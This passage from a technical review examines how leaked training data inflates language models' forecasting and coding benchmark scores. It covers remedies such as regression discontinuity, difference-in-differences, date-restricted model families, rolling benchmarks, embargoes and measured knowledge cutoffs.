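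The gain was also concentrated on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved and used it to predict the gain in five difficulty groups at two doses. Seven of the ten predictions fell within the margin of error. The largest miss was in the hardest group, where the forecasts had moved only about 16% of the way to the outcome, compared with about half on the easier questions. A formula that uses the same w for every question therefore overstates leakage in that group.

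This was one model with a short period of extra training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) had inserted test questions during pretraining. They trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added questions with their answers, repeated up to 256 times, to the training text of one model in each pair. They too chose the number of copies of each question at random. Zhang and Stadie re-analyzed the published results for the largest pair, whose models each had 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training text. The table gives the average gain across four standard tests.

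| Copies in the training text | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The figures for one and four copies are uncertain because the clean model's accuracy varied by up to 5 points between the groups of questions. The gains with more copies are much larger than this variation.

Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of a text had less effect when the training data was larger. Their smaller models also forgot material that appeared only in the first quarter of training. So a tester who knew exactly how often an answer appeared in the training data still couldn't tell how much it had raised the score. The Hubble tests also have no dates, so they can't separate leakage from recency. The twin experiment could separate them because its control had gained recency without the answers. On the topics the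 documents covered, the control's Brier score was 0.036 better than the original model's.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

The first of Zhang and Stadie's remedies, which economists call regression discontinuity, uses the cutoff more precisely. A model's legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, but it can't remember any outcome from after the last day of its training data. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.17 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.20 on those that resolved just after. If nothing else changed on that date, leakage caused the 0.03 increase.

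The method assumes that nothing else, such as a new batch of harder questions, would have made scores jump at the cutoff date. It also depends on having the right date, and developers usually give only a month. A tester can check both by repeating the calculation at other dates, where the jump should be zero.

Real leakage may produce only a small jump. Newspapers and websites may have published little about outcomes from the last few weeks before the cutoff by the time the developer collected the text, so the model has memorized fewer of them. The model also does well on some events that resolve just after the cutoff because they were practically settled before it, such as an election with one-sided polls. Above all, the jump measures leakage only around the cutoff. A model could have memorized the outcomes of 2023 and show no jump at a cutoff in 2025. Estimating leakage over the whole period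 requires extending the trend from after the cutoff back in time. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, the estimate changed sign depending on the type of curve they fitted.

The drop can also overstate contamination. In the copy with planted answers, scores fell by 0.052 at the pretend cutoff, compared with a non-significant 0.012 in the control, but the planted answers had improved scores by only 0.024 on average. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model had become more inclined to answer "no" to everything. This did little harm to its scores before the cutoff, when fewer than a fifth of the outcomes were "yes". After the cutoff, more than a third were "yes", so the same tendency made the forecasts worse and enlarged the drop.

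### Comparing with a clean model

The second remedy, called difference-in-differences, uses another model to estimate how scores would have changed without leakage. Suppose the tested model's average Brier score worsens by 0.05, from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it. On the same questions, a control model whose training data ended before any of them resolved worsens by 0.03, from 0.22 to 0.25. The control's change can't come from leakage, so it must come from recency or from the questions. The remaining 0.02 of the tested model's change is the estimate of leakage, and adding it to the score before the cutoff gives a corrected score of 0.17.

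The control can be a worse forecaster overall, since a constant difference cancels out, but its leak-free performance must change over time as the tested model's would. This is hard to arrange because a control needs an earlier cutoff to be free of leakage, which puts it further in time from every question than the tested model. A weak model is a particularly bad control, because it may forecast too poorly for recency to affect its score much. Zhang and Stadie illustrated this by replacing GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 as the control for a Qwen model, which raised the estimate of leakage from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was significant.

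They also tried asking each question in several wordings and checking the combined answers for a statistical trace of partly remembered outcomes. This method can detect leakage but not measure it, and on real models the result depended on how they adjusted for overconfidence.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests another option for developers, using the Hubble models. The developer inserts a few randomly chosen test questions into the training text and records which ones. The tester can use these known cases to convert a measure of how familiar a text is to the model into a probability that the model trained on it. Ten examples were enough to calibrate a simple version. The tester can then give less weight to questions the model probably saw. If harder questions are more likely to have leaked, this weighting makes the test too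 easy, so the tester also has to estimate how the model would have done on the leaked questions if it had not seen them.

The method works best on heavily repeated questions. The familiarity measures had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for those questions, but only 0.52 to 0.56 for questions inserted once, which is barely better than guessing. The method also relies on recognizing the test question itself. A news report can reveal the answer to a forecasting question without containing any of its words, so the method suits fixed tests better than backtests.

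### Results for deployed models

Zhang and Stadie first looked for jumps at the stated cutoffs of DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to allow for changes in the questions. They found no significant jumps. They then compared five models with GPT-5 before and after July 2025. In the table, a positive figure means a better score in the earlier period. The last column gives the smallest leak the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting.

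| Model | Simple gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive. GPT-5 itself had a gap of about 0.04, although its training data ended in September 2024 and all the questions resolved in 2025 or 2026. The two most negative adjusted gaps are statistically significant. Leakage can't easily explain them, and they suggest that GPT-5's score fell for reasons that did not apply equally to the other models.

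Only GPT-5.5 showed a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts with those of the related models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, which ForecastBench had stored before the outcomes were known, so the comparison forecasts could not contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. That estimate used 90 days on either side of the cutoff; the drop was 0.087 with 60 days and 0.061 with 120. When Zhang and Stadie assumed a cutoff one or two months later, the drop shrank about as much as it should if the real cutoff was in December.

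The jump of 0.078 calls for caution because only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff. The same calculation also gave a significant drop of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, which was not a cutoff for GPT-5.5, and false jumps of up to 0.048 elsewhere. The confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow, although 0.078 is larger than any of the false jumps. The earlier test with MiniMax-M3 and Claude gave GPT-5.5 a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant. But those two models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have remembered some of the same outcomes, which would have hidden part of GPT-5.5's leakage. On balance, the evidence favors some leakage in GPT-5.5, but the size is uncertain. As with the planted answers, the jump may overstate what the model gained from memory.

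LiveCodeBench, which dates programming problems by the contest in which they first appeared, was also used to test whether the method can find leakage in two deployed models where other evidence already pointed to it. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, relative to models with later cutoffs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any of the other dates tested. After an adjustment for the problems' difficulty, GPT-4o's drop remained significant, while Claude's narrowly lost significance.

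Newer models did not repeat the pattern. GPT-5 Mini and a later Kimi model had drops close to zero. GPT-5 had a significant result of −11.9 points, meaning that the comparison models improved much more than it did on the later problems. Zhang and Stadie treat this as a failure of the comparison, and it shows the risk of relying on a single control.

### What a null result rules out

In the nine forecasting tests that found no significant leakage, the smallest leak that each had an 80% chance of detecting ranged from 0.046 to 0.111. Zhang and Stadie calculate this threshold as 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. Five of the nine had at least an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 0.063, the size Zhang and Stadie created with 64 documents per question. None had much chance of detecting the effect of a single document, about 0.01.

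Leaks that small can still reverse a ranking. On the 1,610 harder market questions used in *AIA Forecaster*, the scores of the forecasting system and the market differed by only 0.015, and a leak of that size could pass every one of these tests.

The estimated jump for Kimi K2.6 was 0.022, with a confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.066. If the method's assumptions hold, a jump much above 0.066 is unlikely, but one of 0.05 is possible. This bound applies only near the cutoff. The comparison with GPT-5 could also miss leakage. Qwen3.5's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so it may have trained on outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If it had memorized both equally well, the leakage would cancel out.

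### Exposure without a drop

Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff can also miss contamination. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 questions, each requiring more than five steps of reasoning, from mathematics and physics preprints posted between May 2023 and June 2025. Developers commonly train on such preprints, so the eight models tested should have done better on questions based on papers from before their cutoffs. Instead, their accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from later papers. Accuracy in mathematics did drop for two models, by 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.5 points for o3-mini.

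The researchers then took 400 of the papers and blanked out words in their abstracts for the models to fill in. This time all three models scored lower on papers from after their cutoffs, though only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On a separate collection of mathematics papers, the scores of three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. All the tests used the same type of source text, and whether scores dropped depended on how that text was turned into questions.

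Rewording alone had a similar effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop in LiveCodeBench scores after their training cutoffs, but the drop disappeared when o4-mini changed the names, setting and numbers in each problem and kept the solution method the same.

*Test of Time* also looks at OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so the researchers could pick 40 papers that were certainly in it. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The paper behind the question ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 17.5% for questions that a language model had written from the same papers. This agrees with the Hubble results, in which a model that had trained on paraphrased test questions failed to answer the originals.

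So the lack of a drop doesn't show that the training data were clean, as the researchers stress. The model may have read the papers but gained little from them on these questions, because rewriting lowers w in the leakage formula. That would be good for the test, because the score would be close to what the model could achieve without having seen the source. But the questions may also have become easier over time, which could hide a real drop. The researchers suggest this as a possible reason for the rise in accuracy after the cutoff.

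Rewording probably protects a forecasting test less well than a programming test. A new story around a programming problem can keep a model from recognizing a solution it has memorized, but a reworded question about who won an election still has the same answer. In the researchers' third experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell after its training cutoff by 7.6 points with the original wording and by 5.0 points with questions reworded by o4-mini.

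## Does walk-forward testing work for language models?

A language model's score on data from before its training cutoff mixes skill with memory, and a tester can't separate the two without knowing how the model would have done if its training had stopped earlier. Analysts can find this out for a trading rule because refitting it on older data takes seconds. Walk-forward testing, which Robert Pardo described in a 1992 book on trading systems, repeats that refitting across the whole dataset. Croushore and Stark tested their economic forecasts in much the same way, refitting their model every quarter.

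### Refitting a trading rule year by year

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the strategy, including all its settings, on a training window such as 2015 to 2017.
2. Freeze it and record its result in the test window that follows, such as 2018.
3. Move the test window forward by its own length, to 2019, and refit. A rolling training window drops its oldest year as it moves, while an expanding one keeps every year so far.
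4. Repeat until the data run out, and judge the strategy only on the test windows.

In an invented example, an analyst chooses each year between a fast rule, which reacts to the last few weeks of prices, and a slow rule, which reacts to the last few months. The last two columns show which rule had the higher average return in the training window and how much that rule earned afterward.

| Year | Fast rule | Slow rule | Choice with rolling window | Choice with expanding window |
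|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14% | 3% | | |
| 2016 | 2% | 4% | | |
| 2017 | 5% | 2% | | |
| 2018 | −4% | 6% | Fast, −4% | Fast, −4% |
| 2019 | 3% | 9% | Slow, 9% | Fast, 3% |
| 2020 | 10% | 1% | Slow, 1% | Slow, 1% |

For 2019, the rolling window covers 2016 to 2018, when the slow rule averaged 4% and the fast rule 1%. The expanding window also includes 2015, when the fast rule earned 14%, so the fast rule leads by 4.25% to 3.75%. Over the three test years, the analyst averages 2% with the rolling window and 0% with the expanding one. Someone who picked the better rule after seeing all three years would have reported the slow rule's 5.3%.

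Walk-forward testing prevents this kind of hindsight, but it doesn't correct errors in the data. If a database lists company accounts under the wrong date, the error affects every test window.

Walk-forward testing also tests a strategy on a single history. If the returns of 2018 and 2020 had come in the opposite order, both windows would have earned 3%. The early tests fit the rule to little data, so a poor result in 2018 may mean only that three years were too few. The analyst can also still tune the procedure. Choosing the rolling window because it earned 2% instead of nothing uses the outcomes of 2018 to 2020, and so does rerunning the test with twenty window lengths and keeping the best.

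### A new language model for every year

Strict walk-forward testing of language models requires a separate model for each test year, trained only on text from before that year. Three research groups have built such families of models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoBERT, which turns text into numbers for other programs to use, and ChronoGPT, which writes text. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve models, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest family of the three.

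| Family | Parameters | Yearly cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT (first versions) | 149 and 124 million | 1999–2024 | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion more |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | About 100 billion tokens for each model |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 2013–2024 | 1 trillion tokens in order of date |

Yan and colleagues trained every model from scratch on the same amount of text, so their models differ mainly in how recent the text is. The other two groups continued training each year's model on the next year's text, which amounts to an expanding window. This takes less compute, because a single run produces every model, but the early models are trained on much less text than the late ones. He and colleagues had so little text from before 2000 that they trained the first ChronoBERT on the same 7 billion tokens more than 70 times.

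Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train, and the run that produced PIT-4B took about 28,000.

### How later text gets past a date filter

Yan and colleagues filtered web pages by the date a program copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything written after 2015. The copying date works like the storage time of an entry in a hospital record. Kelly and colleagues, who used a larger collection of the same kind, describe its dates as publication dates. If they were, the filter would be weaker, because a page published in 2014 and edited in 2018 would pass as one from 2014.

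Printed sources have less reliable dates. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on books and records from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes, yet the model could still describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to journals and other serials. The library catalog listed each serial under the year of its first volume, so if a serial began before 1913, all its later volumes passed the filter too. Financial databases create a similar problem when they date accounts by the last day of the financial year. Luo and colleagues also report that Talkie-1930, another team's 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the US president of 1936.

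Such leaks seem rare, but they are hard to detect in weak models. Luo and colleagues tested recall of 1,744 historical events, counting an event as recalled only if the answer gave the right year and some correct detail. One version of TypewriterLM recalled 0.1% of the events from after its cutoff. It recalled only 6.2% of the events from before the cutoff, which it was supposed to know, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too.

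To test their models, He and colleagues had them complete sentences about presidents and major events. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), the conversational models named the right president in 67 of 83 cases from before their cutoffs and in none from after. That rules out massive leakage, but six elections and six events are a small sample of what later text could reveal.

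A broader check uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For the DatedGPT model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity on company headlines fell until about 2020 and then rose steadily. Headlines can also become harder to predict because their vocabulary or subjects change. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, therefore recommends comparing the rise with that of a control model. Luo and colleagues used a modern Llama model as the control. Events from after 1913 were more surprising than earlier ones for the historical models, but not for Llama. Even so, a rise in average perplexity can't rule out that a few later volumes leaked into the training data.

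Data for the later stages of training is harder to date, because example conversations usually come from recent models or from people alive today. To screen such examples, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and kept only those it classified with full confidence as containing nothing from after 1999, which left more than 425,000. They acknowledge that it may have misclassified some. Kelly and colleagues instead used GPT-5 nano to remove statements that could become outdated. Their instructions include, as an example of what to keep, the fact that version 18 of the programming library React introduced a certain feature. That version came out in 2022, so a model with a 2013 cutoff should not be trained on this fact, even though it will never become outdated.

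Yan and colleagues had a recent model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the document and a short list of others, such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule. The rule keeps out new names and terms, but another recent model picked the documents, and its choices may reflect later events. Luo and colleagues applied a similar rule to TypewriterLM's answers.

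### What the restriction costs

Kelly and colleagues' own test results weaken their argument that avoiding lookahead bias reduces performance very little. On seven tests of reading and common sense, the 2024 version of PIT-4B averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size, which had no date restriction. A Gemma model a quarter of the size scored 58.5%. The gap between the two same-size models was widest on easy school science questions, where PIT-4B scored 54.4% and Gemma scored 81.8%.

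Most of this loss probably comes from smaller training budgets. The cleanest evidence comes from the DatedGPT models, which share a design and were trained on the same amount of text. Moving the cutoff from 2013 to 2024 raised their average on a similar set of tests by only 2.4 points, from 39.4% to 41.8%. But all of these models are weak. They scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

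He et al. compared their conversational models with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a slightly larger model trained on about 31 times as many tokens. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 model's answers to Qwen's 12.6% of the time, and the 2024 model's 16.8% of the time. More money could close part of this gap for models with recent cutoffs, but for early cutoffs there is too little text. Luo et al. ended up with 54 billion tokens for the whole period from 1700 to 1913.

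### Do dated models earn less?

All three groups ran walk-forward tests of their models on stock returns, using each year's model to process the next year's news. The table compares these models' Sharpe ratios with those of models whose training text covered much or all of the test period.

| Test | Trained on earlier text only | Trained on later text too |
|---|---|---|
| News converted to numbers, 2008–2023 | ChronoBERT, 4.80 | Llama 3.1 8B, 4.90 |
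| Headlines rated by prompt, 2007–2023 | ChronoGPT-Instruct, 0.95 | Llama 3.2 3B, 1.76 |
| Headlines rated by prompt, 2014–2024 | DatedGPT, 3.20 | DatedGPT 2024, 3.65 |
| Same headlines | PIT-4B, 3.37 | PIT-4B 2024, 3.52 |
| Same headlines | PIT-4B, fine-tuned, 0.86 | PIT-4B 2024, fine-tuned, 1.46 |

In the first test, He and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the next day's returns from the numbers, and each month they averaged the regressions from all earlier months. Llama was more than 50 times the size of ChronoBERT and had trained on later text, but the two Sharpe ratios did not differ significantly, so neither advantage seems to have helped much. He and colleagues point out that the regression can make up for a model's weaker grasp of language, so the result may not hold where the model makes the forecast itself.

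In the second test it did, and the gap was much larger. He and colleagues divide 0.95 by 1.76 and conclude that at least 54% of the predictability remains without leakage. They call this a conservative lower bound because ChronoGPT-Instruct is also the weaker model. The bound is a reasonable rough guide, but both ratios are uncertain estimates. Size mattered too, since Llama 3.2 1B, which had also trained on later text, reached only 0.38.

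Yan and colleagues made a better comparison, because each of the last three rows compares earlier models with the latest one in the same family. They also estimated what the later training added by regressing returns on the clean model's rating and the difference between the two models' ratings. For DatedGPT, a one-standard-deviation rise in that difference went with a next-day return 26.4 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). They interpret this as a premium from lookahead bias, but two clean models that made different mistakes would also show a premium, because each model's ratings would add information to the other's. The simpler comparison gives a smaller effect of 4.7 basis points. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rating itself went with a return 28.3 basis points higher for the clean models and 33.0 higher for the 2024 model. Some of that gap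 may come from the 2024 model's slightly better language skills.

Kelly and colleagues found the reverse with their own models. They converted news into numbers, formed monthly portfolios from January 2014 to May 2020, and got Sharpe ratios of roughly 1.0 to 1.5. The fine-tuned dated models outperformed the fine-tuned final model, which had trained on text from the entire period. They suggest that learning to predict later text may change how a model represents news without improving its forecasts of returns. Chen and colleagues' numerical models had also usually done worse with extra future data. So even within one family of models, later text can help or hurt, depending on how a tester uses the model and on the period tested.

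### Why a dated model can't replace the one under test

A walk-forward test in finance evaluates a procedure that the analyst can repeat in full for every year. For a frontier model, one of the most capable available, that procedure is the developer's entire training process. Outsiders can't repeat it, and the developer would have to pay for it again at every cutoff date. A small model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can be tested without lookahead bias, but its score doesn't measure how well the frontier model reasons or how many outcomes it has memorized.

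A dated model could serve as the control in a difference-in-differences comparison, but a weak control can greatly distort the estimate, as Zhang and Stadie showed by replacing GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 as the control. The dated models are even weaker than GPT-3.5.

The models' design also involves some hindsight. Researchers built a model with a 2013 cutoff using methods invented years later, which they chose because those methods had worked. Such a model's Sharpe ratio in 2014 may be free of later news, but no investor could have earned it, because nobody could have built the model then.

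### Keeping the model and moving the questions

The cheaper alternative is to keep the same model and regularly replace the test questions. For *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) write questions from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, film plots, research abstracts and public datasets, and add puzzles that a program can generate afresh. Every question has an answer that a program can check. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole set would be replaced about every six months. They publish each new batch a month late, which keeps it out of other developers' training data for a little longer.

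The original benchmark had 18 tasks in six categories. *Position* (2026), which analyzes a more recent version, counts 21 datasets in seven categories and results for 58 models.

Each programming problem in LiveCodeBench carries a date, so a tester can use only those published after a model's cutoff. According to LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6*, the problems come from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The public set is cumulative, so nobody has to retire old problems, but it is useful for new models only while it keeps growing. According to systems-analysis.ru, the sixth release was still the latest as of 10 July 2026. The set has no clean problems for any model with a cutoff after the newest problem in that release.

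Recent questions may still have appeared in a model's training data. LiveBench's mathematics questions included some from the 2024 AIME, an American contest held early that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked near the top, had a training cutoff in April 2024, after the contest. White and colleagues had changed the wording and the order of the answers, which may have reduced the advantage of having seen the original questions. The description in the benchmark's title later changed from "contamination-free" to "contamination-limited".

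*AntiLeakBench* also objects that newly published material can't guarantee clean questions and takes a lot of human work to collect. A new contest problem may repeat an old idea, and a news article may contain facts that have been public for years, so *AntiLeakBench* relies on facts that have changed. For forecasting, a tester can go further and ask about events that haven't happened yet.

A rolling benchmark introduces new questions, and possibly new faults, with every release, while a fixed one accumulates corrections over the years. In June 2024, for example, LiveBench's maintainers withdrew a reasoning task because the program that extracted the answers had produced misleading results.

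### When the new questions are harder

Suppose model A scores 60% on a batch of questions from the spring, and model B, released later, scores 60% on a batch from the autumn. They are equally good only if the batches are equally hard. Finance has a similar problem. A trading rule that earns 5% in a crash has done better than one that earns 5% in a boom, so analysts subtract the market's return before comparing them.

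LiveBench's difficulty did change. After two updates, the average score of the models present throughout had fallen by about 1.2%, which White and colleagues attribute to harder questions. The first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, leaving 778 of the 1,000 questions unchanged from the start. To lower the average that much, the new questions must have been noticeably harder than the rest, or the retired ones noticeably easier.

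White and colleagues also report that the ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between consecutive versions. This is weak evidence that rankings stay the same when the questions change, because consecutive versions shared at least 868 of their 1,000 questions. A proper test would compare two versions with no questions in common.

The most direct remedy is to run the old model on the new batch. If model A scores 52% on the autumn questions, B is 8 points better on the same test, and the autumn batch was 8 points harder for A. LiveBench's maintainers do this every month, running the 40 to 50 models they keep on the leaderboard through about 200 questions. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores from the same release are directly comparable.

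A rerun compares the two models fairly on the autumn questions, but it can mislead a tester who uses it to convert scores between batches. Model A's drop of 8 points may come from recency, if the autumn questions concern events or software that its training data barely covers. Those questions might be no harder for B, which has a later cutoff, and adding 8 points to its score would then exaggerate its progress. Recency has no fixed size or direction in Zhang and Stadie's theory, so a tester can't subtract a standard amount. Or A may have memorized some of the spring questions, in which case the drop measures how much leakage had raised its spring score.

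Using several reference models makes it easier to tell these explanations apart. If all of them finished training before the spring batch and all their scores drop by about 8 points, harder questions are the most likely cause. If scores drop most for the models with the oldest cutoffs, recency probably contributes. Models with downloadable weights are the safest choice, because a company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own service.

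The other remedy is to repeat some questions in every batch. Exam boards use these anchor questions to compare exams from different years. Suppose the spring and autumn batches share 50 anchors, and A answers 25 of them correctly in the spring while B answers 29 in the autumn. B is 8 points ahead on identical questions, so equal scores on the rest would suggest that the rest were about 8 points harder in the autumn. But a gap of four questions out of 50 could easily arise by chance, and a reliable comparison needs several hundred anchors. LiveBench has anchors as a side effect of replacing only a sixth of its questions at a time. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes another benchmark, KoLA, that deliberately combines stable sources such as Wikipedia with recent material.

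Anchors are also the questions most likely to leak, because they stay in use longest. If B trained on text that included them, its 8-point lead may come from memorization, in which case the tester would wrongly conclude that the autumn batch was harder. Replacing the anchors gradually limits this risk but makes comparisons over long periods less precise. With a sixth of the questions changing each month, releases more than about six months apart may share no questions, so a tester has to link them through the releases in between. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, six links have a combined error of about 5 points (2 × √6), which is larger than the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard.

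## How long an embargo is needed, and how many clean questions remain?

New questions prevent leakage only if they cover events after the model finished training. Financial modelers similarly leave a time gap, or embargo, between the training data and the test data. A longer embargo makes leakage less likely but leaves less data to test on. For a recent language model, the clean period may last only a few months.

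### Purging and embargo in finance

Cross-validation divides the data into blocks and tests on each in turn after training on all the others, including later ones. This gets more out of the same data than walk-forward testing does. With financial data, however, information can leak between the training and test blocks, because an outcome such as a 20-day return may begin in one block and end in the next. Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative researcher, introduced purging and embargo in 2017 to prevent such leaks.

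Suppose an analyst has 250 daily observations, each pairing the information available that day with a share's return over the following 20 days. The analyst tests on days 101 to 150, which leaves 200 days for training.

1. Purge the days before the test whose outcomes run into it. Day 81's return runs through day 101, so days 81 to 100 go. Day 80's return ends on day 100, so day 80 can stay.
2. Purge the days after the test that fall within its outcomes. Day 150's return runs through day 170, so days 151 to 170 go. Day 151's return, for example, shares 19 of its 20 days with day 150's.
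3. Add the embargo. Prices may take a few days to absorb the news of the test period, so the analyst also removes days 171 to 173.

This leaves 157 training days. The embargo applies only after the test block, because earlier days can't show delayed reactions to it.

López de Prado also proposed testing on several blocks at once. Choosing two of six blocks gives 15 possible test sets, and the results combine into five complete histories. For a language model, each test set would require a separate training run.

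### What the gap must cover for a language model

Outsiders can't delete text from a language model's training data, so they have to remove test questions. Suppose the training data end on 30 June. Two companies announce a merger in March, a regulator objects in May, and the companies call off the deal on 10 July. A tester who keeps every question that resolved after 30 June would keep a question about whether this merger will go through. If its as-of date is 1 April, the forecast would still have lookahead bias, because the model may have read about the regulator's objection. To remove such questions, the tester has to require that the as-of date also comes after the end of the training data.

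If the as-of date is 1 July, the objection is legitimate information and there is no leak. But the question is easy, because the deal was already likely to fail. A human forecast from the same day would show how predictable the outcome was to people then.

The tester also needs a margin in case the training data end later than the developer says, which might happen if later training stages use newer data. For example, Anthropic (2026) says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback and bug reports, which could mention events more recent than anything in the pretraining text.

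A developer can change a model's standing instructions after release, so no margin protects against newer facts in them, such as the line about Trump's inauguration in the Claude app's instructions. A tester can avoid the developer's instructions by using its programming interface and supplying their own. Jia (2026) warns in *HindsightBench* that several 2026 models also search the web or use other tools by default, so the tester has to switch these off.

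### Where a model's knowledge ends

Early evidence that a model might contain information from after its stated cutoff was suggestive but weak. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it knew of no meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date of the meeting as 15 November. Officials did not announce that date until 8 November. But in October newspapers had already discussed a possible November visit, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed the day.

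Some developers now publish both the date a model's training data ends and an earlier date through which its knowledge is most reliable. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable through January 2025. The earlier date is useful to someone who wants correct answers, but a backtest that started from it would include six months that the model had trained on.

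A developer's published dates can also conflict. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ends in August 2025. A 2026 table in Anthropic's *Models overview* appears to give August 2025 as the date through which the model's knowledge is reliable, and January 2026 as the end of its training data.

Researchers can look for where a model's knowledge ends themselves by asking about dated facts and finding where its accuracy collapses. *Dated Data* (2024) called this point the effective cutoff and found that it often differed from the reported one, partly because recent copies of the web contain a lot of old text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. Jia gave models a date and asked whether the market went up or down. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* used economic figures, share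 prices and interest-rate decisions.

| Model | Developer's date | Measured end of knowledge | Facts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Economic and financial figures |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Market direction |
| GPT-5.4 mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | Market direction |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About May 2025 | July 2025 | Market direction |
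| Grok 3 | November 2024 | December 2024 | News |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Economic and financial figures |

The DeepSeek date comes from *Re-Search* (2026), which cites a public summary covering only some of the data. Seven models in Jia's study have an official date. The measured date was earlier than the official one for five of them, the same for one and a month later for one.

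Stated cutoffs therefore look mostly cautious, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* recommends choosing test periods by measured dates, with a margin. For Llama 3.3, this could add up to ten quarters to the test period. But the model could still answer news questions about events in 2023, and this knowledge could inflate the results of a backtest that began in late 2021. Similarly, GPT-5.5's recall of market movements faded after June 2025, but Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage in its forecasts up to its stated cutoff in December. A measured date marks when recall of one type of fact drops below a chosen threshold, so it is safer to start the test period at the later of the measured and stated dates.

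Refusals can also make a model's knowledge appear to end earlier than it does. Developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared date, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the answer is in the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, out of 2, was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. It refused 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in those periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may reflect a separate stage of training.

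A model's knowledge can also fade in steps after its stated cutoff. In a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, it dropped at the stated cutoff of September 2021 and again in April 2022, which suggests that the model had some information about the months between. If the same was true of the version that Glasserman and Lin used, the first six months of the period they treated as clean were not entirely clean.

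Asking a model for its cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer gives. GPT-5 labeled some facts from before its measured cutoff as unknown to it, but answered 75% of the questions about them correctly, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

### A few months or the release date

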